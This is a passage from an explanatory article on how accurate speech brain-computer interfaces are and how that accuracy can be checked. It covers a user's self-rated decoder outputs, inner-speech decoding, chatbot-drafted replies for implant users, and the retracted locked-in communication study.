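With Harrell's permission, Card and colleagues published examples of each rating. One sentence with a single wrong word begins "and the computer is taking that attention and turning it into words". He probably said "intention", and most readers would guess this because the rest of the sentence describes how the implant works.

Another sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", is rated mostly correct, but it is grammatical and nothing in it shows which words are wrong. The man may have been making something else, or making a game for someone else. The sentence "very decision because you will see so many jokes" has the same rating but is obviously garbled, so a listener would know to ask for clarification.

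Sentences marked incorrect can also contain fluent errors. One includes "i want to get access to the premium waters for the anna doll". A carer who read this might act on the request without realizing it was wrong.

When asked how he separated the two lower ratings, Harrell said a sentence needs at least two thirds of its words right to be mostly correct. Card and colleagues print his answers in a supplement. His rule is easy to apply, but it ignores which words are wrong. The earlier output "we did hear the rain today", for "we did not hear the wren today", would count as mostly correct because five of the seven intended words are right.

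### Harrell as the source of ground truth

Harrell can judge better than anyone whether the screen shows what he meant. The researchers told him to be strict and count "cat" for "cats" as an error. He also has a good reason to be honest, because they warned him that the decoder could get worse if he marked wrong sentences as correct.

However, he may mistake a plausible sentence on the screen for what he said, or accept a slightly wrong one to keep a conversation going. He also isn't impartial, since he helped design the system's interface and depends on the system every day. The published studies don't show how often any of this affects his ratings.

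The user estimates that he presses the wrong rating button for less than 1% of sentences, which could be as many as 1,800 of the 183,060. He also switches the ratings off three or four times a week, because his chair is too far from the eye tracker or because he needs to speak quickly in an emergency. He says this probably affects less than 1% of his sentences. But a mistake could do the most harm in an emergency, and there are no ratings to show how well the decoder works then.

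At least one of his estimates can be checked against the system's logs. He thought he managed to correct a sentence completely about 30% to 40% of the time. The logged rates were 40% and 41% for the earlier correction screens and 59% for the latest, so his estimate was roughly right for the older screens but too low for the newest. This is mildly reassuring about his honesty, since he didn't exaggerate the system's success, but it also shows that his recollections are imprecise.

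The 14,000 incorrect sentences represent fewer than 14,000 separate messages that Harrell failed to get across. He believes that most of the completely wrong ones come from his "obsession about trying to get the exact right word". If he tries a difficult word six times and fails each time, the total may rise by six for a single message.

He also finds that the decoder does worse on sentences of three words or fewer, because the language model has less context. This matters in practice because many urgent messages, such as "stop" or "not that one", are that short. Longer sentences are less likely to be perfect, since they contain more words that can be wrong, but he says they are more likely to be at least 85% correct.

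One of the journal's referees asked whether the researchers had tried to measure the accuracy of the ratings. They replied, in the *Peer Review File*, that they were unsure how to do so objectively and couldn't reasonably ask Harrell what he had meant in every imperfect sentence. They could instead choose a few sentences at random and have him type what he had meant before he saw the decoder's version. Comparing his typed sentence with the output and with his later rating would show how often he accepts errors.

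If they checked 150 sentences that he then rated correct and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of such ratings were wrong. At six words a minute, typing 150 sentences of average length would take about four and a half hours, which he could spread over several months.

### Training on sentences he has confirmed

Harrell's ratings also affect what the decoder learns. Brain signals change slowly, so the software keeps adjusting the network in the background while he uses it. This requires recordings paired with the correct words. Some come from the zero to 20 prompted sentences he does at the start of each day. The rest come from his own sentences that he has confirmed are correct.

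The software randomly assigns about two thirds of the new sentences to training and sets the rest aside for validation. It trains on recordings from that day and three earlier days, and keeps the adjusted network only if it does better on the validation sentences.

This arrangement saves Harrell a lot of tedious calibration, but it could train the decoder on errors he accepted. Suppose he attempts "wren" 100 times and the screen shows "rain" 30 times. He rejects 24 of the errors and accepts the other 6. His confirmed sentences now include 70 recordings of "wren" labeled correctly and 6 labeled "rain", so about 8% of those labels are wrong.

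The validation sentences would contain about the same proportion of wrong labels, so validation can't catch this problem. On those labels, a decoder would score higher for reproducing the errors he accepted than for getting every "wren" right. A few scattered mistakes would probably do little damage, because the 70 correct labels outnumber them. The danger is greater when he regularly accepts the same substitution, such as a common spelling of a rare name.

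Even perfectly accurate ratings would leave a gap in the decoder's training data. In this example, the decoder could learn the most about its mistakes from the 24 rejected recordings, but they don't enter training unless Harrell corrects them first. (He can mark corrected sentences as correct, but the researchers don't explicitly say that these count as confirmed.) He used to leave some one-word errors alone, but now he always checks whether he can fix them, because the researchers explained how important this was. He usually skips the worst sentences, so the decoder's most serious failures probably remain underrepresented in its training.

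In 2024, Card and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know whether this kind of recalibration could continue indefinitely without independent records of what he meant. The later copy-task results are encouraging because, after many months of training partly on sentences he had confirmed, the decoder still got more than 99% of prompted words right with vocalized speech. That figure should have fallen if errors in those sentences had seriously damaged the decoder's ability to recognize common phonemes.

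But the prompts could miss errors that affect only words Harrell uses at home. Researchers could look for these errors with a regular copy task that includes the names and unusual words he often needs, and keep those recordings out of training. They could also train a second decoder only on prompted sentences and run it on recordings from home. If the main decoder consistently wrote "rain" where the second one wrote "wren", they could ask him which word he meant, since either decoder could be wrong.

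A bug found on day 412 shows how a problem with background training can go unnoticed. By then, Harrell had been using the system independently for more than four months. Card and colleagues describe the bug as a major fault in the calibration code, and accuracy at home improved as soon as they fixed it. They don't say when it began or how they found it. Without a record of Harrell's intended words, a fall in accuracy could easily be blamed on tiredness or a difficult subject.

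The bug also makes the published average harder to interpret. The 53.3% combines sentences from before and after the repair, and from before and after a more accurate phoneme network replaced the old one around day 600. An earlier draft of the paper charted ratings from after day 412 separately, but the researchers removed that chart during peer review to make room for results on sentence length. The published version still shows ratings by day, with a higher share of correct sentences in later months, but doesn't give a single figure for the current system.

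### Sentences decoded while he was asleep

The speech detector runs continuously, and it sometimes mistook Harrell's brain activity during sleep for attempted speech. The decoder then produced what the researchers call nonsense "sentences". These episodes were an accidental signal-blind control, because the software assembled words from its dictionary when there was brain activity but no intended message.

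The researchers used the eye tracker to estimate how often this happened. They classed Harrell as tired or asleep if it had recorded no gaze for at least two minutes. By this measure, the decoder produced 3,714 sentences while he was tired or asleep and 139,364 while he was alert. On 37% of days, it produced at least five sentences while he was tired or asleep.

These figures are approximate because Harrell sometimes sits too far from the eye tracker for it to work, so some of the 3,714 sentences may be things he really said. In a separate session, the researchers also recorded him while he was awake, sleepy, trying to sleep and asleep. Brain signal strength differed clearly between these states, so a future detector might use it to stop decoding when he falls asleep.

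Harrell can withhold a false sentence, because a sentence is spoken aloud or typed into his computer only if he chooses. People near the screen could still see the text, however. The decoder trains only on sentences that he confirms. Yang and colleagues note that a confirmation step can prevent unwanted utterances but takes time and can interrupt a conversation.

To study his alertness, the researchers used a measure that could also help find fabricated content in ordinary sentences. They counted the changes needed to turn the phonemes estimated by the neural network into those in the language models' final sentence. On one example day, sentences with weaker brain signals tended to need more changes.

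The difference measures how far the language models departed from the network's output. The researchers treat a larger difference as a sign of worse decoding, though the change may have repaired an error or introduced one. The software can calculate the difference for every sentence without knowing what Harrell meant, and could highlight the sentences with the largest changes. This would miss errors where the network estimated the wrong phonemes and they happened to form a plausible word.

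### Filtered words and private conversations

Since day 484, the interface has included an optional filter for bad language. If Harrell swears while the filter is on, the output can differ from what he meant even when the decoder got his words right. This is at most a minor loss of control as long as he chooses the setting. But anyone checking the output needs to know whether the filter was on, or they might blame the decoder for a word the filter removed.

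Harrell can also turn on a privacy mode, added on day 462. A red border appears around the screen, and the system saves neither the brain recordings nor the text. He can talk without leaving a record for the researchers, but nobody can later study how accurately the system decoded those conversations, which may well differ from the rest in vocabulary and subject.

For the same reason, Card and colleagues do not share the brain recordings or transcripts from his independent use. They have released the data behind their figures, so others can repeat the statistics. But nobody outside the team can run a different decoder on the home recordings to see where its output differs.

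### Limits acknowledged by the researchers

The evidence comes from one man, and Card and colleagues don't know how well the system would work for people with other conditions, other kinds of electrode or implants in other places. During the 2024 study, Harrell had normal hearing and still had some voluntary control of his mouth and throat. The researchers couldn't say then whether the approach would keep working if he lost all ability to speak.

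Wires connect the equipment to his head, and a trained carer needs about 20 minutes to set it up each day. The computers are too bulky for him to take out of the house. The researchers did not systematically study fatigue or the effects of long-term wear.

Harrell says that the implant "is not perfect" but that he can't imagine his life without it. In Harrell and Card's *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, he asks for a portable system, a wireless connection, and a decoder that produces his voice in real time instead of writing text first. Such a decoder would let him take part in conversation more naturally, but he could no longer read and correct a sentence before other people heard it.

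## Inner speech, and replies drafted by a chatbot

Harrell attempts to speak, and he decides which sentences the computer reads aloud. Inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, is harder to check because much of it isn't meant for anyone else and leaves no trace outside the head. Chatbots that draft replies for implant users raise a different problem because the user decides to send the message but may have written very little of it.

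### Imagining a sentence on cue

*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with four people who had electrodes in the motor cortex, including Harrell and T12. In the first experiment, a word appeared above a red square. When the square turned green and the word vanished, the participant either attempted to say the word or only imagined saying it. With seven possible words, guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. A simple classifier identified 72.6% of T12's imagined words and 97.9% of her attempted ones. The New York Times (2025) reported that it did little better than guessing on Harrell's imagined words.

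Three of the participants then imagined saying whole sentences shown on a screen while a decoder like Harrell's produced text in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rate was 14% for Harrell, 24% for T12 and 33% for a woman known as T16. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, it ranged from 26% to 54% across three sessions with Harrell and T16. Those sessions had only 15, 25 and 29 test sentences, so the rates are rough, but they are far higher than Harrell's error rates for attempted speech.

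The cue establishes only what the participant was supposed to imagine. Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, points out that nobody can verify that people follow such instructions. This hardly matters when the output matches the cue, because a decoder with a 125,000-word vocabulary is unlikely to produce the right sentence unless the participant imagined it. But when the output is wrong, the decoder may have failed or the participant's mind may have wandered, so the published error rates may slightly overstate the decoder's errors.

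### Words that nobody asked for

People also talk to themselves without being told to. To see whether the implants would pick this up, Kunz and colleagues used tasks in which people tend to use particular words.

T12 memorized a row of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers didn't tell her how to remember the arrows, but expected her to repeat something like "up, right, up" to herself. Before she moved, classifiers could distinguish sequences that differed by a single arrow in any of the three positions.

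The signal might have come from planning the hand movement, so the researchers ran two further tasks. In one, T12 had to remember only one arrow, and in the other she copied a shape made of three lines, which is easier to remember as a picture. The classifiers did no better than chance on either. The signal was stronger when the researchers asked her to memorize arrows in words than as an image, although she made no mistakes either way. This is good evidence that the electrodes picked up inner speech. The effect was weaker in T16 and appeared only after the cue to move.

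In the counting task, Harrell and T16 looked at a grid of 100 coloured shapes and counted those of one kind, of which there were 10 to 20. The decoder could output only number words, so getting numbers from it doesn't show that the participants were counting. But the decoded numbers rose during the trial, even though the decoder's language model treated each number independently and so didn't favour rising sequences. They increased by an average of 0.48 per word for Harrell and 0.33 for T16, where a perfect transcript of someone counting in ones would give 1. There was no such rise when the same decoder was run on recordings of imagined sentences.

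An ordinary decoder would have revealed much less. With the large-vocabulary language model used for attempted speech, the decoder produced an average of 0.45 number words per trial for Harrell and 2.0 for T16.

Kunz and colleagues also gave participants prompts such as "think about your favorite quote from a movie". The decoder produced more words after these prompts than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers chose not to publish it, partly for privacy and partly because they couldn't tell whether it reflected what the participants were thinking. They conclude that nobody has yet decoded complete, intelligible sentences from free thought.

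### Why free inner speech has no outside record

Nothing outside the head records inner speech the way a microphone records spoken words or a keyboard logs typed ones. Asking people what they were thinking interrupts them or relies on their memory, and if they have already seen the decoder's output, they may mistake it for their own thought. Kunz and colleagues note that private inner monologue may not unfold as definite words, so there may be no exact wording to recover.

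The remaining tests are indirect. An experimenter can choose a task that makes certain words likely, as with the arrows and the counting, or change how much a person relies on words while keeping everything else the same. These tests can show that inner speech affects the recording, but not that a particular decoded sentence is what someone thought.

Because nobody can collect a transcript of spontaneous inner speech, Jain used silent reading as a substitute. One participant read about 240,000 words, shown one at a time, during 49 hours of EEG. The decoder placed the right word in its top ten more often than chance, and its accuracy kept improving with more data. But removing the electrodes over the visual areas and nearby regions cut the word-level gain by about a third, so the decoder probably relied partly on how the words looked, even though the typeface changed every time. The experiment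 also uses the text on the screen as its record of inner speech, but a person can read a word without saying it inwardly.

A stronger language model could make fabricated inner speech harder to notice. In *Decoding Inner Speech with an End-to-End Brain-to-Text Neural Interface*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) used one to write sentences directly from T12's and Harrell's brain activity, including the cued inner speech from the 50-word task. They could check those sentences against the cues. If someone ran a similar system on the recordings of free thought, it might turn the gibberish into fluent sentences, and there would be no record to show that it had made them up.

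### Keeping private speech off the screen

In Michigan Public's *These brain implants speak your mind — even when you don't want to* (2025), Nita Farahany, a law professor who writes about brain privacy, calls the prospect of decoding a person's inner voice "unsettling". The concern also applies to implants designed for attempted speech. Kunz and colleagues found that decoders trained only on attempted speech could decode inner speech better than chance, because inner speech produces a similar but weaker neural pattern for the same word.

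A decoder can still learn to tell the two apart. The researchers mixed attempted and imagined words within the same session, so that slow drift in the signal couldn't explain a difference, and averaged the activity for each. The line between the two averages defines what they call the motor-intent dimension:

v = (a − b) / ‖a − b‖

Here a is the average activity for attempted speech, b is the average for inner speech, and dividing by the distance between them gives v a length of 1. Suppose two electrodes give a = (4, 5) and b = (1, 1). Then v = (0.6, 0.8), and a and b score 6.4 and 1.4 along v. A new recording of (2, 2) scores 2.8, which is closer to the inner-speech average. When the researchers removed this dimension from the data, their classifier confused attempted and imagined versions of a word more often but identified the word itself about as well.

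They then trained a decoder on both kinds of speech, labelling attempted sentences with their phonemes and inner sentences as silence. In tests on recorded data, it output nothing during most inner speech and decoded attempted speech as accurately as before. The researchers have not yet tested it in real time.

This method won't help someone who wants to communicate by inner speech, because the decoder must then respond to inner speech. Kunz and colleagues therefore tried a keyword that nobody is likely to think by accident, "chittychittybangbang". The software suppressed all output unless it detected the keyword. T12 imagined 40 sentences with the keyword and the same 40 without it, and the system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials.

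That result is promising, but the test was small. If a user has 1,000 private phrases a day and the system wrongly unlocks on 1% of them, it would reveal ten phrases a day. Even if none of the 40 trials without the keyword had unlocked the system, the true rate of false unlocks could still be as high as 7%. The language model also treated the keyword as equally likely to be present or absent, which was right for the test, but in daily life most inner speech wouldn't include it. Lowering the keyword's assumed probability to match would reduce false unlocks, but the system would miss the keyword more often.

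The keyword controls only whether anything comes out. Once the system is unlocked, the decoder can still get words wrong or invent them.

### An imagined sentence from a new implant

In September 2026, the neurotechnology company Paradromics announced that the first person with its Connexus implant was using it to speak in her own words. She is a Michigan woman with a motor neuron disease that has severely impaired her speech. Unlike Harrell's implant, hers sends data wirelessly through the skin. The company says her first freely chosen sentence, "Okay, I have a lot to say", came out exactly as she intended.

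She produced that sentence by attempting to speak. A Washington Post story carried by News India Times describes a video in which she instead only imagines the words, without moving her lips, to give marriage advice: "Don't sweat the small stuff."

This is an advance towards communication by inner speech, because she evidently chose the advice herself instead of reading a cue. But the sentence is a stock phrase, and almost any language model would complete it correctly after "don't sweat the". The system may have decoded all five words from her brain signal, or only the first three. A sentence with a surprising ending would be stronger evidence, as would an error rate over many imagined answers that she had recorded beforehand by some other means.

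Matt Angle, the company's chief executive, describes the implant as "the world's most sophisticated conduit between human intention and AI" and expects users to control AI models with it. Some people with other implants already use chatbots to write their messages.

### Replies from ChatGPT and Grok

On July 11, 2024, Synchron, which makes an implant that sits in a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, announced a chat feature based on OpenAI's models. Mark, a 64-year-old man with ALS, had been testing it for two months. He told CNBC, in an interview carried by NBC Los Angeles, that it offers several possible replies to a message, so one or two clicks give him most of a sentence. He has used it to arrange a doctor's appointment and chat about gardening.

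The chatbot can draw on text, sound and images. Medical Device Developments adds that the feature sorts its suggestions by context, including the user's emotion. Synchron says it doesn't share brain data with OpenAI. This protects Mark's privacy, but it also means the chatbot drafts replies without information from his brain recordings, which are used only to operate the menu.

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, has ALS and can't speak. He types by moving a cursor with his brain activity. In *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*, Tangermann describes how Smith invited questions on X and answered them with help from Musk's chatbot Grok. One reply says that he is "typing this straight from my brain" and compares his early control of the cursor to a drunk mouse. Smith later told MIT Technology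 Review that he had asked Grok to turn existing text into full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said.

Readers would probably take that reply as a patient's own, unusually vivid account of his implant. Because Musk controls the implant company, the chatbot and the network, Tangermann asks whether he could be influencing Smith's answers. There is no evidence that he did, but readers can't tell how much of the enthusiasm came from Smith and how much from Grok.

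### What a click can convey

If a chatbot offers four drafts, choosing one conveys at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. It conveys less if the user has a habitual choice. Someone who picks the first draft 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time conveys an average of

0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 3 × 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.36 bits

Two clicks with four options each give up to 4 bits, enough to choose among 16 messages. By comparison, a ten-word sentence composed from a vocabulary of only 50 words can convey up to 10 × log₂ 50, or about 56 bits. (Real sentences convey less because some words are predictable.)

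The user's brain signal only selects which of the chatbot's drafts to send, so the chatbot determines everything the drafts have in common. If all four drafts accept an invitation, the user can't decline it by choosing one of them. Adding a "none of these" button raises the maximum information per selection only from 2 to 2.32 bits, but it lets the user reject all four.

When someone types a message letter by letter with a cursor, the brain signal determines every letter, apart from slips. Harrell's speech decoder falls between this and a chatbot's draft, because its language model influences the choice of words but his attempted speech supplies most of the evidence. Smith's replies combine cursor typing with chatbot drafting. Keeping the text he gave Grok next to the published answer would show how much Grok added.

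A chosen draft doesn't meet the full definition of a faithful output, since the user's brain activity didn't determine most of its content. It may still match what the user meant, just as a person who signs a letter written by an assistant can sincerely stand by every word. But a word error rate can't show whether it does. If the reference is the draft the user clicked on, the error rate will be zero even when the user would have written something quite different.

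### Voluntary and authentic speech

*Neuroprosthetic Speech* (2019), a paper on the ethics of these devices, distinguishes voluntary speech, which the user meant to produce, from authentic speech, which truly represents the user. A private thought that appears on the screen is authentic but involuntary. A sentence the user released may be voluntary but inauthentic if the decoder changed its meaning or a chatbot supplied an opinion the user doesn't hold. The nonsense Harrell's decoder produced while he slept was neither voluntary nor authentic.

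Each problem calls for a different kind of control. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, a 2024 review, uses "executory control" to mean control over whether to speak, and links "guidance control" to whether the output has the right meaning. The keyword gives T12 executory control. A menu of drafts gives Mark plenty of it too, since nothing is sent without a click, but he has little guidance control unless he edits the text. The review warns that signals for starting speech can make conversation slower and less continuous.

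Maslen and Rainey argue in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* that automatic shaping of speech raises more serious ethical problems than similar help with movement. A corrected sentence may commit its speaker to something they didn't say, whereas a robotic arm that corrects its grip still picks up the cup its user wanted.

A device can also change what people try to say, before it decodes anything. Rainey (2023) notes in *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices* that skilled users may choose words the device handles well. Suppose the birdwatcher from the earlier example learns that the decoder always turns "wren" into "rain", and starts attempting "small brown bird" instead. The decoder gets all three words right, so comparing its output with the attempted words reveals no error, even though the speaker has given up the word they wanted.

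### Speed, effort and authorship

Both methods have substantial benefits. NINDS, the US neurological institute, reports that participants in the inner-speech study preferred imagining speech to attempting it, mainly because it took less physical effort. Mark says the suggested replies save him time and energy. Without such suggestions, a person who needs several minutes to type a sentence may give a one-word answer or miss the conversation, which also misrepresents them.

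The drawback is that users may accept words, jokes or opinions they wouldn't have chosen. Smith told MIT Technology Review that a friend had asked him for gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses. Smith picked the chatbot's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots, which he praised as creative and funny. The joke was harmless, but the friend may reasonably have thought it was Smith's. The same process could supply a political opinion or an answer to a doctor's question.

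Evidence about whether users feel such messages are their own is still anecdotal. Mark said he was impressed by how often the suggestions reflected what he would normally say, and Smith accepts responsibility for his messages. But accepting responsibility for a message is different from having thought of it, and neither man's remarks show how the drafts affected what he said. Mark can still speak, so he can easily correct a misleading text, unlike a user with no other way to communicate.

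Researchers could test this on a small random sample of messages by asking users to note the gist of their reply before seeing any drafts, then comparing the notes with the drafts they chose. Weeks later, they could mix the sent messages with rejected drafts and ask the users which ones they had sent. Shuffling the order of the drafts would show how often people simply take the first. If always sending the system's first draft would have produced 70% of the same messages, the user's choice changed only 30%.

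### Letting the user set the balance

*Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* (Sankaran, Moses and colleagues, 2023) defines agency as the ability to write and send messages that carry out one's intentions. It recommends a separate detector for when the user intends to speak, so that the decoder isn't always running. An earlier implant using this approach detected 98% of attempted words.

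They also recommend decoding brain signals that are active when people want to communicate but not during private thought. In 2023, they considered private speech highly unlikely to appear in the signals that control the mouth. The counting and arrow experiments have since weakened that assumption. The motor-intent dimension partly replaces it by separating attempted from inner speech, but it doesn't show whether a silent sentence is meant for someone else.

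Sankaran and colleagues suggest using an attempted hand movement, which is easy to distinguish from speech, for commands such as opening a menu or approving an important message. The same movement could turn decoding off. They also call for ways to correct errors, which Harrell's menus now provide.

They distinguish two uses of language models, autocorrect and autocomplete. Autocorrect interprets what the user tried to say. They argue that as long as brain signals are noisy, autocorrect brings the output closer to the user's intention, so restricting it to protect the user's control could backfire. Autocomplete predicts what comes next, which is faster but gives the user less control. Synchron's suggested replies take this further, because the chatbot can write most of a message before the user has expressed any view.

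Sankaran and colleagues want users to be able to choose the language model's weight, λ in the scoring rule, and to change it with the situation. A user might accept more guesses in return for speed in casual conversation, while accuracy matters more in legal testimony. However, as in the "wren" example, a lower λ helps some speakers and causes more errors for others, so a user would need to test different settings on sentences with known wording before relying on one in court.

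## People who cannot confirm what the interface says

Harrell can read a sentence on his screen and reject it, although his ratings still leave some doubt about the decoder's accuracy. People in a completely locked-in state can't nod, blink or point to show that a message is wrong, because they have lost control of every muscle, including those that move the eyes. ALS can lead to this state if a ventilator keeps the patient alive.

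When people cannot confirm what the interface says, its output is the only evidence of what they want. It may also be the only sign that they are awake and following the conversation. *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, a 2024 study, notes that doctors can hardly establish whether such a patient is conscious, because the patient can't respond. If the interface fails, the decoder may be at fault or the user may be asleep, and even sensible answers may have come from something other than the user.

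### Yes and no from blood oxygen

In January 2017, *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, PLOS Biology) reported that four people with advanced ALS could answer yes-or-no questions. Two were completely locked in and two were entering that state, and all four seemed to have regained a way to communicate. The senior researcher was Niels Birbaumer of the University of Tübingen, a pioneer of brain-controlled spelling devices.

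The team used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the scalp to measure changes in blood oxygen. In each session, the patient heard 20 recorded statements in the voice of a relative or carer. Half were true ("You were born in Berlin") and half were false counterparts ("You were born in Paris"). After each statement, the patient thought "ja, ja" or "nein, nein" for 15 seconds. The team trained a classifier to tell the two responses apart, and in later sessions a computer announced which answer it had recognized. The team then asked open questions, such as whether the patient had back pain.

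Chaudhary and colleagues reported that more than 70% of answers were correct. For three patients, the averages in sessions with feedback or open questions were between 75.8% and 78.8%. But those averages include only sessions in which accuracy exceeded a chance threshold, and they exclude 160 of the three patients' 480 statements. With random guessing, at least 14 of 20 answers would be right in about 6% of sessions, and accuracy in those sessions would average 72%. More sessions passed the threshold than chance can explain, but the averages overstate the classifier's overall accuracy.

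Open questions have no known answer, so the team judged the replies by whether they were consistent and seemed plausible to relatives. They suggested trusting an answer if the patient gave it seven times out of ten over a long period. Ten coin tosses give the same result at least seven times in 34% of cases, and a classifier biased towards "yes" would meet this threshold even more often. Three patients repeatedly answered "yes" to questions about their quality of life. Chaudhary and colleagues took this as a sign of a positive attitude to life, though they urged caution and called for replication.

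### Shuffling the answers

Spüler (2019) reanalysed the team's published recordings in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*. His classifier was right 49.4% of the time and did not significantly beat chance on any of 42 days. A preprint version of his *Appendix to “No Evidence for Communication in the Complete Locked-in State”* lists 56 days, two of which passed the significance threshold, compared with about three expected by chance.

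He also found an error in the test that had shown a difference between "yes" and "no" responses. Chaudhary and colleagues had averaged each of the 20 channels over all trials and sessions, then treated the channels as separate pieces of evidence. This is like using 20 thermometers in one room to compare a single Monday with a single Tuesday. Their readings will be similar to one another, but they can't show that Mondays are generally warmer.

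Spüler checked the test by randomly reassigning the "yes" and "no" labels, which should have removed any real difference. The test still showed a significant difference in all ten shuffles. When he kept the variation between sessions, no patient's data showed a significant difference.

Chaudhary, Pathak and Birbaumer published a response to his commentary the same day. They argued that different algorithms naturally give different results, and that combining sessions at random includes periods when a patient was asleep or inattentive. They also objected to averaging channels from different parts of the brain. They acknowledged that they had uploaded only 28 of one patient's 58 sessions, and they supplied the rest.

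The point about sleep is reasonable, since Harrell's decoder also produced nonsense while he slept. But researchers have to exclude such sessions by a rule fixed in advance, such as the presence of slow waves in the EEG, and not by how well the classifier performed. Spüler had also tested each channel separately and found nothing significant, although his strict correction for 1,860 comparisons could have hidden a weak effect. The reply doesn't explain why the original test found differences between randomly labelled answers.

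### The investigations and the retraction

Spüler, then a researcher at Tübingen, had raised his concerns with the authorities in 2018. The University of Tübingen announced in June 2019 that an investigating commission had found scientific misconduct (*Untersuchungskommission stellt wissenschaftliches Fehlverhalten durch Tübinger Hirnforscher fest*, 2019). The researchers had left out data without stating clear criteria, although their paper said they had eliminated no sessions. For every patient, the number of days with data differed from the number in the paper. For one patient, the paper gave results for 12 days, but the commission received data for only eight. The commission also found that a former colleague had warned the senior professor in November 2015 that a correct analysis gave no significant results.

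The German Research Foundation (DFG), which had helped pay for the work, published its own findings that September in *Scientific Misconduct* (2019). It found that the researchers had not filmed all the examinations, contrary to the paper, and had left out a lot of data without making this clear enough. It barred Birbaumer from applying for its grants for five years and Chaudhary for three. It did not judge whether the method could work.

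In October, the journal warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2019) that the data and conclusions might be unreliable. In December, its editors withdrew the paper in a *Retraction* (2019) that cites the two misconduct findings. The researchers refused to sign the retraction, stood by their data and conclusions, and said they would challenge the findings in court. The editors also withdrew the reply to Spüler in a second *Retraction* (2019).

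Birbaumer's lawsuit against the foundation ended in a settlement. According to DFG (2022), both sides agreed that the foundation had followed its procedures and that the sanctions would end on January 1, 2023. The court made no final ruling on the misconduct allegations, and each side kept its own view of them.

The misconduct findings alone don't show that the patients failed to communicate. Spüler's reanalysis, which found no signal in the data he had, is more direct evidence. The missing films and recordings matter more here than in most experiments because the patients can't say what happened.

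### Spelling with a tone

Birbaumer and Chaudhary tried again with an implant. In March 2019, surgeons placed two 64-electrode arrays in the motor cortex of a man with ALS, who had consented by eye movement while he still could. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes how he learned to use the implant.

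At first the team asked him to attempt or imagine movements, but this produced no consistent signal. On day 86 they switched to neurofeedback, in which a person hears or sees a measure of their own brain activity and learns to change it. Software turned the firing rate at a few electrodes into a tone between 120 and 480 Hz. The man heard a high or low target tone and tried to match it with his own. He first succeeded on day 98. He then held the tone high to answer "yes" and low to answer "no". From day 106 he used these answers to spell, as a synthetic voice read out groups of letters and then single letters.

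The team could check the tones he produced against the target tones. In the practice blocks just before spelling, he matched 4,936 of 5,700 targets, or 86.6%. The team usually let him spell only if he had matched at least 80% in a block. Guessing would match 16 of 20 targets (80%) only about 0.6% of the time, so these results are strong evidence that he could control the tone.

They are weaker evidence about the sentences he spelled, because each letter took several choices. If a letter took five choices, and each was right 86.6% of the time, all five would be right only 49% of the time. He could delete mistakes, but that took more choices. On his first three days of spelling, the team also asked him to copy known words, and he correctly spelled his own name, his wife's and his son's. After that, the team relied mainly on the tone test.

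The team held sessions on 135 days, with these results:

| Result | Days |
|---|---|
| He did not reach the required accuracy with the tones, so did not try to spell | 28 |
| He tried to spell but produced nothing intelligible | 63 |
| He produced intelligible text | 44 |

On the successful days he managed about one character a minute. Many of his messages were requests about his care, such as "kop?f immerlqz gerad", which the team read as "head always straight". He also asked for soup, a beer and a loud album by the band Tool, and invited his four-year-old son to watch a film with him.

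Random selections could not plausibly have produced these messages. With 30 options per selection, the chance of spelling a particular five-letter word is about 1 in 24 million. However, the raters who judged the text intelligible were three of the paper's authors, and the family or the experimenters decided what misspelled phrases meant. The experimenters also chose the electrodes and could watch the phrase take shape. There is no evidence that they steered the spelling, but a better check than having the participant copy names they knew would have been to have him spell words they didn't know in advance.

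Outside researchers disagreed about the study, according to the New York Times' *Brain implant allows fully paralyzed patient to communicate* (2022). Natalie Mrachacz-Kersting of the University of Freiburg called it "solid". Brendan Allison of the University of California San Diego said it should be taken with "a massive mountain of salt" because of Birbaumer's history. By 2022, three years after the operation, the man's answers had become much slower and were often impossible to make out. Jonas Zimmermann, who co-wrote the study, suspected technical problems such as ageing electrodes.

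Allison had a competing claim. He co-wrote *Complete Locked-in and Locked-in Patients* (Guger, Spataro and colleagues, 2017), which tested communication by having patients count vibrations on one wrist. Spüler objected that each patient had answered only ten questions. A patient who guessed would get at least eight right 5.5% of the time, so even a score of 80% falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

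### Questions with known answers

If a patient can't confirm an answer, researchers can ask questions whose answers they already know. The best-known example is *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* (Monti et al., 2010), which used fMRI to test 54 patients in Cambridge and Liège. The patients had disorders of consciousness, which are different from the locked-in state. Five could change their brain activity on request, and one of them used this to answer questions.

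Scientific American's *Brain scan allows unconscious patient to communicate* describes a patient who answered questions by imagining playing tennis for "yes" and walking through a house for "no", which activate different parts of the brain. He was asked six questions, such as "Is your father's name Alexander?", and answered five correctly. The scan showed no response to the sixth.

Six yes-or-no questions have 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of answers. One set has all six right and six sets have exactly five right, so guessing gets at least five right with probability

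(6 + 1) / 64 = 7/64 ≈ 11%

If the unanswered question doesn't count, the patient got five out of five, which guessing would produce 1/32 of the time, or about 3%. This lower figure is fair only if the researchers decided that the sixth scan showed no response before comparing it with the right answer. If they could drop any one wrong answer afterwards, the chance would go back up to 7/64.

Testing more people also makes it more likely that someone will score well by chance. If all five responsive patients had guessed the answers to six questions, the probability that one or more of them got at least five right would have been 1 − (57/64)⁵, or 44%.

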